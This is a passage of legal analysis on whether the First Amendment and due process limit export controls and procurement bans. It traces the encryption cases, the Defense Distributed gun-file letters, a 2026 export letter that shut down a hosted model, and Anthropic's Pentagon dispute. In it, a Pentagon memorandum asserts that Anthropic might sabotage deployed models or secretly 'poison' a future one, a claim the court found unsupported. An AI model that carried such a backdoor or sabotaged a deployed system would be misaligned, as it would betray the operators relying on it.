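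Bernstein lost one argument in 1997 that bears on Legion's lawsuit. He claimed that encryption software was informational material, which the Berman Amendment shields from IEEPA controls. He said the amendment's exception for export-controlled items covered only those controlled in April 1994, before encryption came under the export statute. Patel read the exception to include later additions, because Congress would have expected the list of sensitive items to change. Government lawyers could cite her reasoning to argue that the exception now covers controls under ECRA. They would have to stretch it, though, because she was dealing with new items under an existing statute, not a new statute.

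On appeal, the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999). Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, first considered whether he could challenge the rules as a whole without applying for a licence. A plaintiff can do that if a licensing scheme gives officials very broad discretion and is closely enough connected to expression to create a real danger of censorship. The rules obviously gave officials that discretion. To show the connection to expression, Fletcher relied on statements from cryptographers that they use source code to explain methods precisely, much as economists use graphs. Snuffle took up fewer than four printed pages, and the version Bernstein submitted could not encrypt anything because it left out the hash function.

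The government argued that source code differed from a recipe or blueprint because it could operate a computer directly. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until another program has translated it. More importantly, she refused to accept that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could remove constitutional protection. She then found that the rules lacked the procedural safeguards (discussed below) that the Supreme Court requires of censorship schemes.

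She also limited the ruling. The court did not decide that all software is expressive, and it took no position on object code. Judge Myron Bright joined her but saw some merit in the dissent's argument about what the code does, and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, comparing source code to a tool for building an encryption machine. He said a few academics might use the code to exchange ideas, but most people wanted it to protect their messages, not to read. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules only as they applied to his own scholarship.

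The panel's opinion lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, withdrew the opinion and announced that a larger group of the court's judges would rehear the case. The rehearing never took place. After the January 2000 rule, the Ninth Circuit returned the case to Patel, and Bernstein amended his complaint again. According to Bernstein's website, he still objected to having to show the government his material before he could discuss it with foreign cryptographers.

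At a hearing in October 2002, a Justice Department lawyer assured Judge Patel that officials did not want researchers at conferences to e-mail them about every change to an algorithm. In 2003 she dismissed the case because Bernstein no longer faced a real threat of enforcement, without deciding whether the revised rules were constitutional. A law professor's blog post, *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), reprints her assurance that Bernstein could return to court if the government made "a concrete threat of enforcement" against him.

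### Junger and the course website

Peter Junger taught a course in Ohio on computers and the law, and wanted to post encryption programs he had written on the course website. In June 1997 he asked the Commerce Department to classify his material. The department replied on 4 July that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, but would need a licence to export it electronically if it contained controlled code.

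Junger sued without applying for a licence, and in 1998 a district judge ruled against him, reasoning that people export encryption code "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas".

The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000. Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000), in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce*, compared source code to a musical score, which most of the public cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. A court then considers what the code can do when deciding whether the government has good enough reasons to regulate it.

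Martin's approach leaves the government a lot of room to regulate software. Under the intermediate scrutiny he described, officials must show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way". He accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but the evidence did not settle whether it did in this case. The rules had changed three months earlier, so he told the district court to first consider whether Junger could still challenge them as a whole. The Sixth Circuit never held the encryption controls invalid.

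### Which rulings bind courts today

*Junger* binds federal courts in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Judges elsewhere may follow it if they find it persuasive.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew its panel's opinion in *Bernstein*, so the opinion binds no court, including those in California, where Anthropic is based. A lawyer can still quote Fletcher's reasoning but has to disclose the withdrawal. Patel's and Richey's decisions are trial court rulings, which other judges need not follow, even in the same district. The government told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the appeals court had neither reversed nor vacated Richey's decision when it sent Karn's case back. That gives the government some support, but it does not make the decision binding precedent, and the appeals court's own order was unpublished.

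The mistaken version of this history is understandable. In May 1999, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' headline *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* fairly described the panel's ruling. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* still calls Patel's 1997 decision "the leading case" on encryption and the First Amendment. The 2003 blog post instead calls *Junger* the leading case, and *Junger* is the better case to cite as precedent.

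The lawsuits may still have helped to change the policy. The White House announced its new approach on 16 September 1999, four months after the panel's ruling and two weeks before the court withdrew that ruling, so officials had reason to fear losing. But *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) traces the new rules to "a protracted tug of war" between the government and the computer industry, which had products to sell abroad. We can't tell from the dates how much the lawsuits and industry pressure each contributed.

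Later appellate decisions have mostly followed Martin's two steps. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that computer programs, including those in object code, can be speech. But it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did.

The D.C. Circuit took a similar approach in *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), another challenge to the law against breaking digital locks. In 2024 it also refused to treat that law's exemption process as a scheme for licensing speech. These decisions matter more for Legion's case than *Bernstein* does, because Legion sued in Washington. The Ninth Circuit, where Anthropic is based, has been cautious too. In *CDK Global v. Brnovich* (2021), it rejected a software company's claim that Arizona was forcing it to speak by requiring it to write code that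 gave others access to its data system.

### Source code, weights, access and answers

For AI, the claim is strongest for source code. A researcher who posts a training program is sharing text that people wrote and other programmers can read, as Bernstein and Junger wanted to do. The issue seldom comes up now because the EAR excludes published software. According to Harvard Law Review, that exclusion puts First Amendment values into the regulations. The issue would come up if BIS removed the exclusion for AI code, as it did for encryption in 1996.

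Model weights are a harder case because they resemble object code, on which the *Bernstein* panel took no position. People cannot read weights the way they could read Snuffle, but they can run them, which they could not do with Snuffle as submitted. Nelson's description of a machine that people export for what it does therefore fits weights much better than it fits Snuffle.

A developer could still make a case as Bernstein did, by proving how people in the field communicate. Researchers publish weights so that others can check their results, look for hidden flaws and study what a model has learned. If enough of them testified that an article could not convey the same findings, a judge might treat the publication of weights as scientific expression. That argument suits a university laboratory that posts a model for anyone to examine. It would have done little to help Anthropic in June 2026,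 because the company does not publish its weights.

The holding in *Junger* does not apply directly to hosted access, because Anthropic publishes neither the source code nor the weights. A judge who followed Nelson would say that the customer is renting a capability. In the cryptography cases, the code was arguably speech and running it was the function. But running an encryption program turns a message into gibberish, while running Fable 5 produces answers in sentences, which look like speech.

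The free speech claim for hosted access therefore depends on whether the model's answers are protected speech, which courts have only begun to consider. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that they were speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. Her ruling was provisional and binds no other court.

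Anthropic could argue that it shapes Fable's answers through training, as an editor shapes a newspaper. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to show. Justice Barrett wondered in a concurring opinion whether that would still hold if a company left the choice to an AI system. A developer makes choices when it trains a model to refuse some requests and answer others in a particular way, but it does not choose or see most individual answers in advance.

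The argument based on users avoids that difficulty. An American who asks Fable to explain a court ruling wants information, and the right to receive information does not obviously depend on whether a person composed it. Users also write their own speech with the model's help. The June letter did not formally stop Americans from using Fable in either way, but it caused a shutdown that stopped both uses.

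Foreigners outside the United States generally can't claim First Amendment rights. Fletcher considered this irrelevant in Bernstein's case because he was asserting his own right to speak to a foreign audience, not that audience's right to listen. Anthropic could make the same argument about answers it sends to customers in Toronto, but only if the answers are its own speech. That is the weakest part of the free speech claim, and it matters most for the foreign customers the letter was meant to exclude.

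### Whether an informed letter has the Freedman safeguards

If a licence requirement does restrict speech, it normally needs procedures that keep officials from acting as unchecked censors. The Supreme Court set out three in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor must be the one to go to court and prove that the restriction is justified. Judges disagree about whether the third requirement applies to every licensing scheme, but Fletcher did not need to decide because the encryption rules failed the first two.

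A separate line of cases requires clear licensing standards. In *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected a city's permit system for newspaper racks because the mayor could refuse a permit just by saying it was not in the public interest. An informed letter is no better than the encryption rules on most of these points.

| Requirement | Encryption rules of December 1996 | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
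|---|---|---|
| Short, fixed deadline | 90 days, but none after referral to the President | Restriction until further notice; 90 days for a licence application, with referral and uncounted delays |
| Prompt court review | None under the rules | No APA review; constitutional and ultra vires claims only |
| Government goes to court and carries the burden | No | No; the applicant faces a presumption of refusal |
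| Clear standards | Consistency with security and foreign policy interests | A test for military-intelligence risk, but none suited to ordinary customers |

The government has two good replies. First, the informing clause in section 744.22 is a general rule about goods, software and technology. The 1996 rules named encryption source code and covered its publication, which is why Fletcher let Bernstein attack them as a whole. A court would be unlikely to strike down a clause that also applies to pumps and computer chips because officials once used it on a chatbot, so Anthropic would have to challenge the letter itself.

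The second reply comes from *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which the Supreme Court decided after the *Bernstein* panel ruled. People who wanted to rally for legalising marijuana had challenged the city's permit requirement for large park events. The Court held that the full *Freedman* procedures are unnecessary when officials do not judge the content of speech. Fletcher had thought that a licensing scheme needed those safeguards whatever its purpose, so this part of her reasoning would be hard to defend now even if the opinion were still in force.

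*Thomas* does not fully protect the letter from challenge, because a permit system unrelated to content still needs adequate standards and effective court review. Chicago's ordinance listed the grounds on which officials could refuse a permit and required them to explain a refusal. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no comparable way to predict whether it could get a licence to serve a bank in Toronto. The government could reply that the company was free to bring a constitutional claim at once, but a judge hearing that claim could not review whether officials had applied the export rules correctly. If a court treated the answers as speech, the lack of standards would be Anthropic's best procedural argument.

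### Function and national security

The case for weaker protection is that a frontier model can find a flaw in a computer system, write the attack and run it with little help from the user, while a text explaining the flaw does damage only if its reader is skilled. So a government that licenses attack tools doesn't seem to be censoring ideas. The same argument appears in the disputes over gun files brought by the group Defense Distributed. It is strongest for a model that acts on other computers and weak for one that summarises a novel, but the June letter restricted both uses.

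The recent Supreme Court decision that most helps the government is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had made it unlawful for American companies to distribute or host the video app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech, and unanimously upheld it under intermediate scrutiny. It found that Congress's aim of keeping China from collecting Americans' personal data was unrelated to content, and it gave substantial deference to the government's predictions about national security.

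Government lawyers could use each of those steps to defend a control on AI models. They could argue that the department cared about foreign access to a hacking capability, regardless of Fable's output on other subjects, and that judges should not replace officials' forecasts with their own. *TikTok* is a stronger precedent than *Karn* because the Supreme Court decided it, so it binds every federal court.

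The TikTok case differs considerably, however. Congress passed the TikTok law after years of public concern and gave the company 270 days to arrange a sale. The law also let the company challenge it directly in the D.C. Circuit, which ruled before the law took effect. The justices stressed that their decision was narrow and depended on TikTok's size, the data it collected and its exposure to a foreign adversary. By contrast, the Commerce Department acted against an American company by private letter, on evidence it has not published, under a statute that bars ordinary review. A court that defers to the government's predictions still needs to know what they are, and Martin's test in *Junger* would require some proof that the danger was real.

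A court would use the more lenient test only if the department's concern was unrelated to content. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court considered a ban on helping terrorist groups, as it applied to people who wanted to tech such groups about international law. The government said the ban regulated conduct, but the Court applied a more demanding test because the plaintiffs' liability depended on what they said. It still upheld the ban, with considerable deference to officials. If the department restricted Fable because the model might tell users how to break into a network, it was objecting to the information in the answers, whereas if it feared that the model would carry out the attack itself, it was objecting to conduct.

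The strictest test applies when the government tries to stop a publication altogether. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, two justices whose votes were needed for the majority would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979, one court found a comparable danger and temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after others published similar information. In *Bernstein*, the government did not argue that Snuffle posed such a threat.

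A working attack on a power grid might meet that test, and a judge could uphold a control limited to such answers. The department would have much more trouble meeting the test for Fable as a whole, because Anthropic found that weaker models already on the market could identify the same flaws.

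## What happened when a State Department letter took gun files off the internet?

The closest earlier case to the June 2026 shutdown also began with a letter. In May 2013 the State Department wrote to Defense Distributed, a Texas group that published designs for 3D-printed guns, and the group took its files down. They stayed off its website for more than five years. No court made a final ruling on whether the government had the power to keep them off, or whether the First Amendment allowed it.

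### The letter of May 2013

In late 2012, Defense Distributed began posting design files that 3D printers can turn into gun parts. The best-known file was for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. The government did not object to Americans having the files, but foreigners could download them too.

On 8 May 2013 Glenn Smith, an enforcement chief in the State Department's arms-export office, wrote to the group's founder, Cody Wilson. TCT Magazine's *The Liberator De-Liberated* (2013) reprints the letter. Smith wrote that, without permission, the group "may have released" controlled technical data, meaning information for making items on the Munitions List. He named ten files, including the Liberator and an anti-tank warhead, and asked the group to request a ruling on each within three weeks. The department had not yet decided whether the law covered any of them, but Smith wrote that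 until it ruled, the group "should treat" them as controlled and remove them from public access "immediately".

Even the government's own account does not make clear whether the letter was a request or an order. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2017), filed in the Supreme Court, describes the letter as requesting that the files come down, but a few lines later says the State Department "directed" the group to get approval before posting them. Wilson did not test which it was, and told Forbes, "We have to comply." A wilful violation could bring up to 20 years in prison. People had already downloaded the Liberator more than 100,000 times in two days, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites such as The Pirate Bay.

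The rulings took almost two years. Under State Department regulations, applicants were supposed to get a preliminary answer within ten working days and could ask for faster treatment after 45 days. The group applied in June 2013, according to the export lawyers Reeves and Heubert (2018), in *Analysis of Settlement Agreement Reached In 3D Gun Printing Case*. It also tried a Defense Department office that can clear technical information for release, but that office sent it back to the State Department. The group sued on 6 May 2015 and notified the court of the rulings on 8 June, about a month later, according to a list of filings kept by one of its lawyers (Blackman, in *Defense Distributed Litigation*). The department ruled that some files were controlled and others were not.

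That same month, the department proposed adding to its regulations a requirement to get permission before putting controlled technical data in the public domain. It described this requirement as "not new". More than two years later, it had not issued the final rule.

### The refused injunction

The group argued that the department was imposing a prior restraint on speech, and asked for a preliminary injunction so that it could publish while the case continued. In August 2015, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas denied the request in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the denial by two votes to one in September 2016.

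Judge W. Eugene Davis (2016), writing for the majority, weighed the harm of wrongly refusing an injunction against the harm of wrongly granting one. A wrongful refusal would deprive the group of its constitutional rights only temporarily. If the court wrongly granted the injunction, the group would post new files and foreign websites would copy them. The files would then stay online "essentially forever", permanently damaging national security even if the government won in the end.

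This reasoning let the court rule against the group without deciding its First Amendment claim. Davis left open whether the files were protected speech, whether posting them was an export, and whether the rules were an unlawful prior restraint. He called these "difficult questions" and agreed with the district court that it was too early to answer them.

Judge Edith Jones dissented. She thought the group had "no practical choice" but to obey, even though the State Department had never tried to enforce these controls against files posted on the internet in almost forty years of administering them. The munitions statute does not define "export", so she gave the word its ordinary meaning of shipping goods to another country, which she thought was different from publishing information domestically for free.

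Jones also considered the control a restriction on content, because the department did not restrict design files for jewellery or model aeroplanes. It therefore had to pass the strictest First Amendment test, which requires a rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. She thought it failed because it required approval for any technical post about listed firearms that a foreigner might see. In her view, it also lacked the *Freedman* safeguards, given the two-year wait, the vague licensing standard and the absence of court review.

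The national security argument did not persuade her either. The government accepted that the same files could circulate at American trade shows and in libraries, where foreigners could also see them. Justice Department lawyers had advised in the late 1970s and early 1980s that requiring approval before publishing unclassified technical data would probably be unconstitutional.

Davis replied that the group wanted to publish many more files than were already in circulation, including instructions for a milling machine that could make the legally regulated part of an AR-15 rifle. He wrote that the world was not yet "awash with the ability to make untraceable firearms", even if it might have plenty of small arms. His comparison of harms is convincing for the unreleased files but much weaker for the Liberator, which anyone could still download elsewhere.

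It also depended on the harm to the group being temporary. In March 2017 the full court declined to rehear the case, and a dissent in *Defense Distributed v. United States* described the group as "effectively muzzled for over three years". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2018. The trial court never made a final ruling on the speech claim because the government settled.

A letter can therefore stay in effect for years without a court ruling on the merits. Defense Distributed obeyed at once, the department was slow to make a decision that the group could contest, and the courts left the restriction in place while they put off deciding the hard questions. From June 2015, however, the department could rely on its formal rulings as well as the letter.

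### The settlement and the Seattle lawsuit

In April 2018 government lawyers were still telling the Texas court that the case threatened the country's ability to control weapons exports. Later that month the parties reached a tentative settlement, which they signed in late June. According to Reeves and Heubert, the State Department promised to pursue a rule taking the files off the Munitions List, lift the restriction in the meantime by a notice on its website, send the group a letter approving the files, and pay $39,581. It did not admit fault or concede that the files had never been controlled, so other people with similar files still needed permission.

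The State Department published the notice on 27 July 2018, relying on a regulation that lets an official temporarily suspend or modify the arms-export rules. Its letter of the same date, *Directorate of Defense Trade Controls Approval of Certain Files for Public Release* (2018), is less than two pages long and approves the files for "unlimited distribution".

Eight states and the District of Columbia sued three days later in federal district court in Seattle, and Judge Robert Lasnik issued a restraining order on 31 July. He replaced it in August with a preliminary injunction in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2018). The difficulty of recalling files now counted against lifting the restriction. Lasnik found that the states would probably suffer irreparable harm because the group planned to make the files available on 1 August. The group later said it had posted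 them as soon as it received the letter.

Lasnik set aside both the notice and the letter under the APA in his *Order Invalidating July 27, 2018, Temporary Modification and Letter* (2019). His first, procedural ground was that the government had not notified two congressional committees, which the munitions statute requires it to do at least 30 days before removing an item from the list. The department argued that the files were not "items" because the list names only broad categories. Lasnik answered that the categories describe actual items and that the department itself had ruled that these files were covered.

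His other ground was that the department had not explained why it changed its mind. In 2015 one of its officials had warned the Texas court that plastic guns could get past metal detectors and be used by assassins or terrorists. An agency may reverse a policy, but it has to explain why it is disregarding findings like these. The department pointed to a general review, which found that small-calibre guns gave the United States no critical military advantage. That review did not address printable guns, and it left out the effects on world peace and foreign policy that Congress had told the department to consider.

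Defense Distributed offered a better reason, that the department had lifted the restriction to avoid violating the First Amendment. Lasnik refused to consider it because the department had not given that reason itself. By settling without conceding anything about free speech, the department had avoided an awkward precedent but given up the most natural justification for its reversal.

The original restriction lasted five years, but a judge blocked the informal loosening after four days. Much of the difference comes from the government's earlier warnings. These had helped it defend the restriction in Texas, but in Seattle the states used them as evidence against the government. The munitions statute also requires the government to notify Congress before removing an item, but not before adding one.

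### The move to the Commerce Department

The government then tried again by publishing a rule. It had notified Congress by the day after Lasnik's decision, according to *Trump Administration Moves Forward to Spread Access to Downloadable Guns* (2019), a statement by the gun-control group Everytown. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2020), issued on 23 January, removed many common firearms and their technical data from the Munitions List. A companion rule put them under the Commerce Department and the EAR. Commenters had objected that the change would leave gun files uncontrolled, so Commerce added a provision that keeps them under the EAR even when someone posts them online.

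Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued the same day. On 6 March, three days before the State Department's rule was due to take effect, Judge Richard Jones blocked it from applying to the gun files in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2020). He thought the states would probably win, partly because the public had no chance to comment on the provision Commerce added.

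The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (Nelson and Whaley, 2021). The case depended on the bar against reviewing the "designation" of defense articles, which had also defeated Karn's APA claim. Judge Ryan Nelson reasoned that the munitions statute uses the same word for the President's power to make the list, and that the executive branch had always used this power to remove items as well as add them, so courts could review neither decision. In his view, Lasnik had been wrong to say in 2018 that they could review removals. The challenge to the Commerce rule failed because ECRA bars APA claims.

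Judge Robert Whaley agreed that the court could not review the Commerce rule but thought it could review the State Department's. He thought Congress wanted to "err on the side of regulation" because it had required notice for removals but not for additions. He also accused the department of hiding the settlement. It had proposed the rule in May 2018 without mentioning printable guns, and published the settlement the day after the comment period closed. About 3,000 comments had arrived by then, and more than 106,000 emails about the gun files followed.

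This ruling makes it much harder to challenge an informal loosening of controls in the western states. Lasnik's 2019 judgment was never reversed, because the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal as moot. But a state that brought the same APA claim there now would probably lose at the start. The failure to notify Congress might still support an ultra vires claim, since the statute expressly forbids removal without notice.

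The states did gain time, because the injunction stayed in effect until 26 May 2021, more than 14 months after the rule was due to take effect (Federal Register, 2021). Commerce then took over the gun files, and its published rule kept them under export control eight years after Smith's letter.

### How a hosted model differs

Davis's reason for refusing an injunction applies less well to a hosted model than to a file. If a judge had let Anthropic keep serving Fable 5 and the government had later won, the company could have switched the model off again. A user might have obtained working attack code in the meantime, and that harm would have been permanent, but the temporary order would not have released copies of the model that could not be recalled. Davis's reasoning applies fully to open weights, because one upload may be enough to spread them permanently.

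The June letter was also far more effective. Smith's letter got the files taken off one website, but copies remained on others. Anthropic controlled access to Fable, so it could cut off every user in an evening. This would help the government argue that its control worked, but it also meant that customers lost more.

Posting a file for worldwide download sends copies abroad, so the State Department had a simpler argument that posting was an export than Commerce would have about remote use of a model. Judge Edith Jones rejected even that argument, but her reading would give Anthropic little help because the statute she was interpreting does not define "export" and ECRA does. Defense Distributed also had a stronger free speech claim than Anthropic would have, because it wanted to publish the files themselves.

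The letters also differed in their legal effect. Smith said that existing rules might already cover the files and offered a procedure for finding out, which took two years. Lutnick's letter created a new licence requirement on the day it arrived, so Anthropic could sue without waiting for a ruling.

ECRA bars APA claims against decisions to lift a control as well as decisions to impose one. The states used the APA against the notice of July 2018, but a state that feared attacks on its hospitals could not have used it against Lutnick's letter of 30 June 2026, even if he had given no reason for thinking the danger had passed. The munitions statute's 30-day notice rule would not have helped either, because the models were never on the Munitions List.

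## Do free speech and due process protect a firm singled out by a directive?

Free speech and due process can protect a company if it proves that officials were punishing it for speaking, or that they had time to hear from it before acting but didn't. The First Amendment forbids the government from retaliating against its critics. The Fifth Amendment's due process clause normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something the company has a right to. A company that receives an is-informed letter could make both arguments, because ECRA leaves constitutional claims open.

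Two federal courts considered Anthropic's free speech and due process arguments in 2026, in its dispute with the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). A judge in San Francisco ruled for the company on both in August, but a divided appeals panel in Washington ruled against it on both in September.

The Pentagon dispute is about government purchasing. The San Francisco case involved 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement law that lets the defence secretary exclude risky suppliers from national security systems. Some reports link this law to the June export letter, but Lutnick cited other provisions, and § 3252 gives the Commerce Department no power over exports.

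### Two posts and a letter

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces the dispute to January 2026, when Hegseth instructed his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. This conflicted with Anthropic's limits on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

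The next afternoon, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, and called the company's leaders "Leftwing nut jobs". A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that nobody who did business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would bar a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

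A formal letter dated 3 March reached Anthropic the following day. It excluded the company from supplying national security systems, took effect at once and allowed 30 days for an appeal. The letter was much narrower than the posts, but it did not withdraw them.

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin suspended all three measures on 26 March. On 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, because the undisputed facts were enough to decide them without a trial. Lawfare explained in its coverage of the July hearing that Anthropic had to bring a second case because the Pentagon had invoked two supply-chain laws. Challenges under one of them go straight to the D.C. Circuit.

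### The four-page memorandum

The government's entire explanation for the measures was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He wrote it on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome.

Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot reach a model running on the Pentagon's systems. It also cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and any replacement model must first pass the department's own tests. Government lawyers then dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. Lin pointed out that many other defence software suppliers could do the same.

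Michael's emails also undercut his memorandum. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". Lin found it hard to believe that Michael had just judged Amodei's company an unacceptable threat to national security.

### Retaliation for criticism

To win a retaliation claim in the Ninth Circuit, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

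Anthropic easily met the first two requirements. Amodei had argued publicly about the military use of AI, which is a matter of public concern even when it comes up in a contract negotiation. The measures threatened to cost the company billions of dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm.

The government had a serious argument that it was not punishing Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without being punished, and the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. The government's lawyers said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without public comment.

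Lin rejected this mainly because of what officials had written at the time. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in a post, and Michael had written in a memorandum that the risk was growing partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The restrictions on Claude had also been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. Lin also relied on the government's statement in a filing that the department feared tampering regardless of its contractual rights. She took this as a concession that accepting the new term would not have saved Anthropic. That inference is weaker, because the department might have worried about tampering and still left Anthropic alone if the company had accepted the term.

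The government also asked for the extra latitude courts give it as an employer or customer. Under *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968) and later cases, a court weighs a contractor's speech against the government's interest in running its operations well. Lin held that this test did not apply, because a boycott covering private companies' unrelated business goes far beyond choosing a supplier. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

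Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case. The military's uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin's order expressly allows, but it does not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude.

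### Why a post on X was final agency action

A court can review an agency's decision under the APA only if the decision is final. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a decision is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. This requirement prevents companies from suing over drafts and passing remarks.

Government lawyers argued that Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic failed this test. They conceded that he had no power to order it and said the court should therefore assume he had not meant what he wrote. Lin answered that a decision can be final even if an official made it informally or without authority. Otherwise, an agency could escape review by ignoring the procedures Congress had set, and the worst violations would be the hardest to challenge.

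Lin looked instead at the post's practical effect. The head of the department had written it in unqualified terms and made it "effective immediately". The Pentagon could enforce it by quietly declining to renew contracts, and law firms were already telling clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Lin compared the post to an Environmental Protection Agency press release announcing that the agency would no longer consider certain pesticide studies on human subjects. The D.C. Circuit treated that press release as a binding regulation in *CropLife America v. EPA* (2003). Once Lin had decided that Hegseth's ban was final, the government's concession meant that it was unlawful.

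She did not decide whether the other part of the post, which directed the department to make the designation, was final by itself, calling that a close question. The designation was unlawful even if the later letter was the final step.

Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, which would exclude a company that openly insists on contract terms. The statute also requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and to explain this to Congress. Hegseth asserted that they were not available, without naming any he had considered. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it. Lin also found the designation arbitrary because the department kept changing its reasons and had produced them after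 announcing the result.

Anthropic lost one claim outright, the one most like the claims that ECRA leaves open. The company argued that Trump's order to every agency was ultra vires because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. Lin relied on *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that alleging the President exceeded a statute does not automatically raise a constitutional claim. Anthropic had mentioned some procurement laws and Congress's control of spending only in passing, which was not enough. An exporter would have the same difficulty if it tried to avoid ECRA's bar by arguing that the government's misreading of the export laws breached the separation of powers.

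The ruling on finality would not help that exporter either, because finality is an APA requirement. The ruling matters for informal controls that officials issue outside the export laws, such as a post or press release telling agencies or contractors to avoid a particular model.

### Notice before the harm

To bring a due process claim, a firm must show that the government took something from it. Damage to its reputation isn't enough alone, but it can be when combined with a change in legal status, a rule lawyers call "stigma-plus". The Pentagon had officially labelled Anthropic a security risk, and the three measures took away its right to compete for government work.

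Lin took this reasoning from *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on the list of Chinese military companies that WuXi AppTec also challenged. The court held that Hesai was entitled to due process because the label hurt its reputation and made it ineligible for some government contracts.

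A court then weighs the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of better procedures against the government's need to act as it did. Officials may sometimes act without warning, for example by freezing a suspected terrorist group's bank accounts before it can move its money. But *Hesai* requires a "particularized need" for speed. Without one, the government must first notify the organisation, disclose the unclassified material it plans to rely on, and let the organisation answer at least in writing. The D.C. Circuit set out these steps in 2001, in a case about the State Department's terrorism list, and applied them again in 2010.

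Lin thought the Pentagon's mistake about backdoors showed why a company should be able to respond before the government acts against it. Anthropic could have explained in a day that it had no access to deployed models, but it learned the department's reasons only after suing. The department had also been negotiating with the company for months, controlled when any new model went into use, and offered no evidence that it couldn't wait. The government pointed out that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterwards, but Lin held that this was not enough without a strong reason for acting before hearing from the company.

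She also cited *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), which resembles a challenge to an export letter more closely than *Hesai* does. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used for training. President Obama ordered it, on security grounds, to sell them. The statute on foreign investment barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, much as ECRA bars APA review. The D.C. Circuit heard the due process claim anyway, because the statute did not clearly bar claims about the fairness of the procedure. Ralls had been able to make its case to officials, but the court held that it should also have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it.

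### The opposite result in Washington

The other supply-chain law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a system, so the government did not have to call Anthropic an adversary. The law normally requires notice before an exclusion, but an agency head can delay the notice for an "urgent national security interest".

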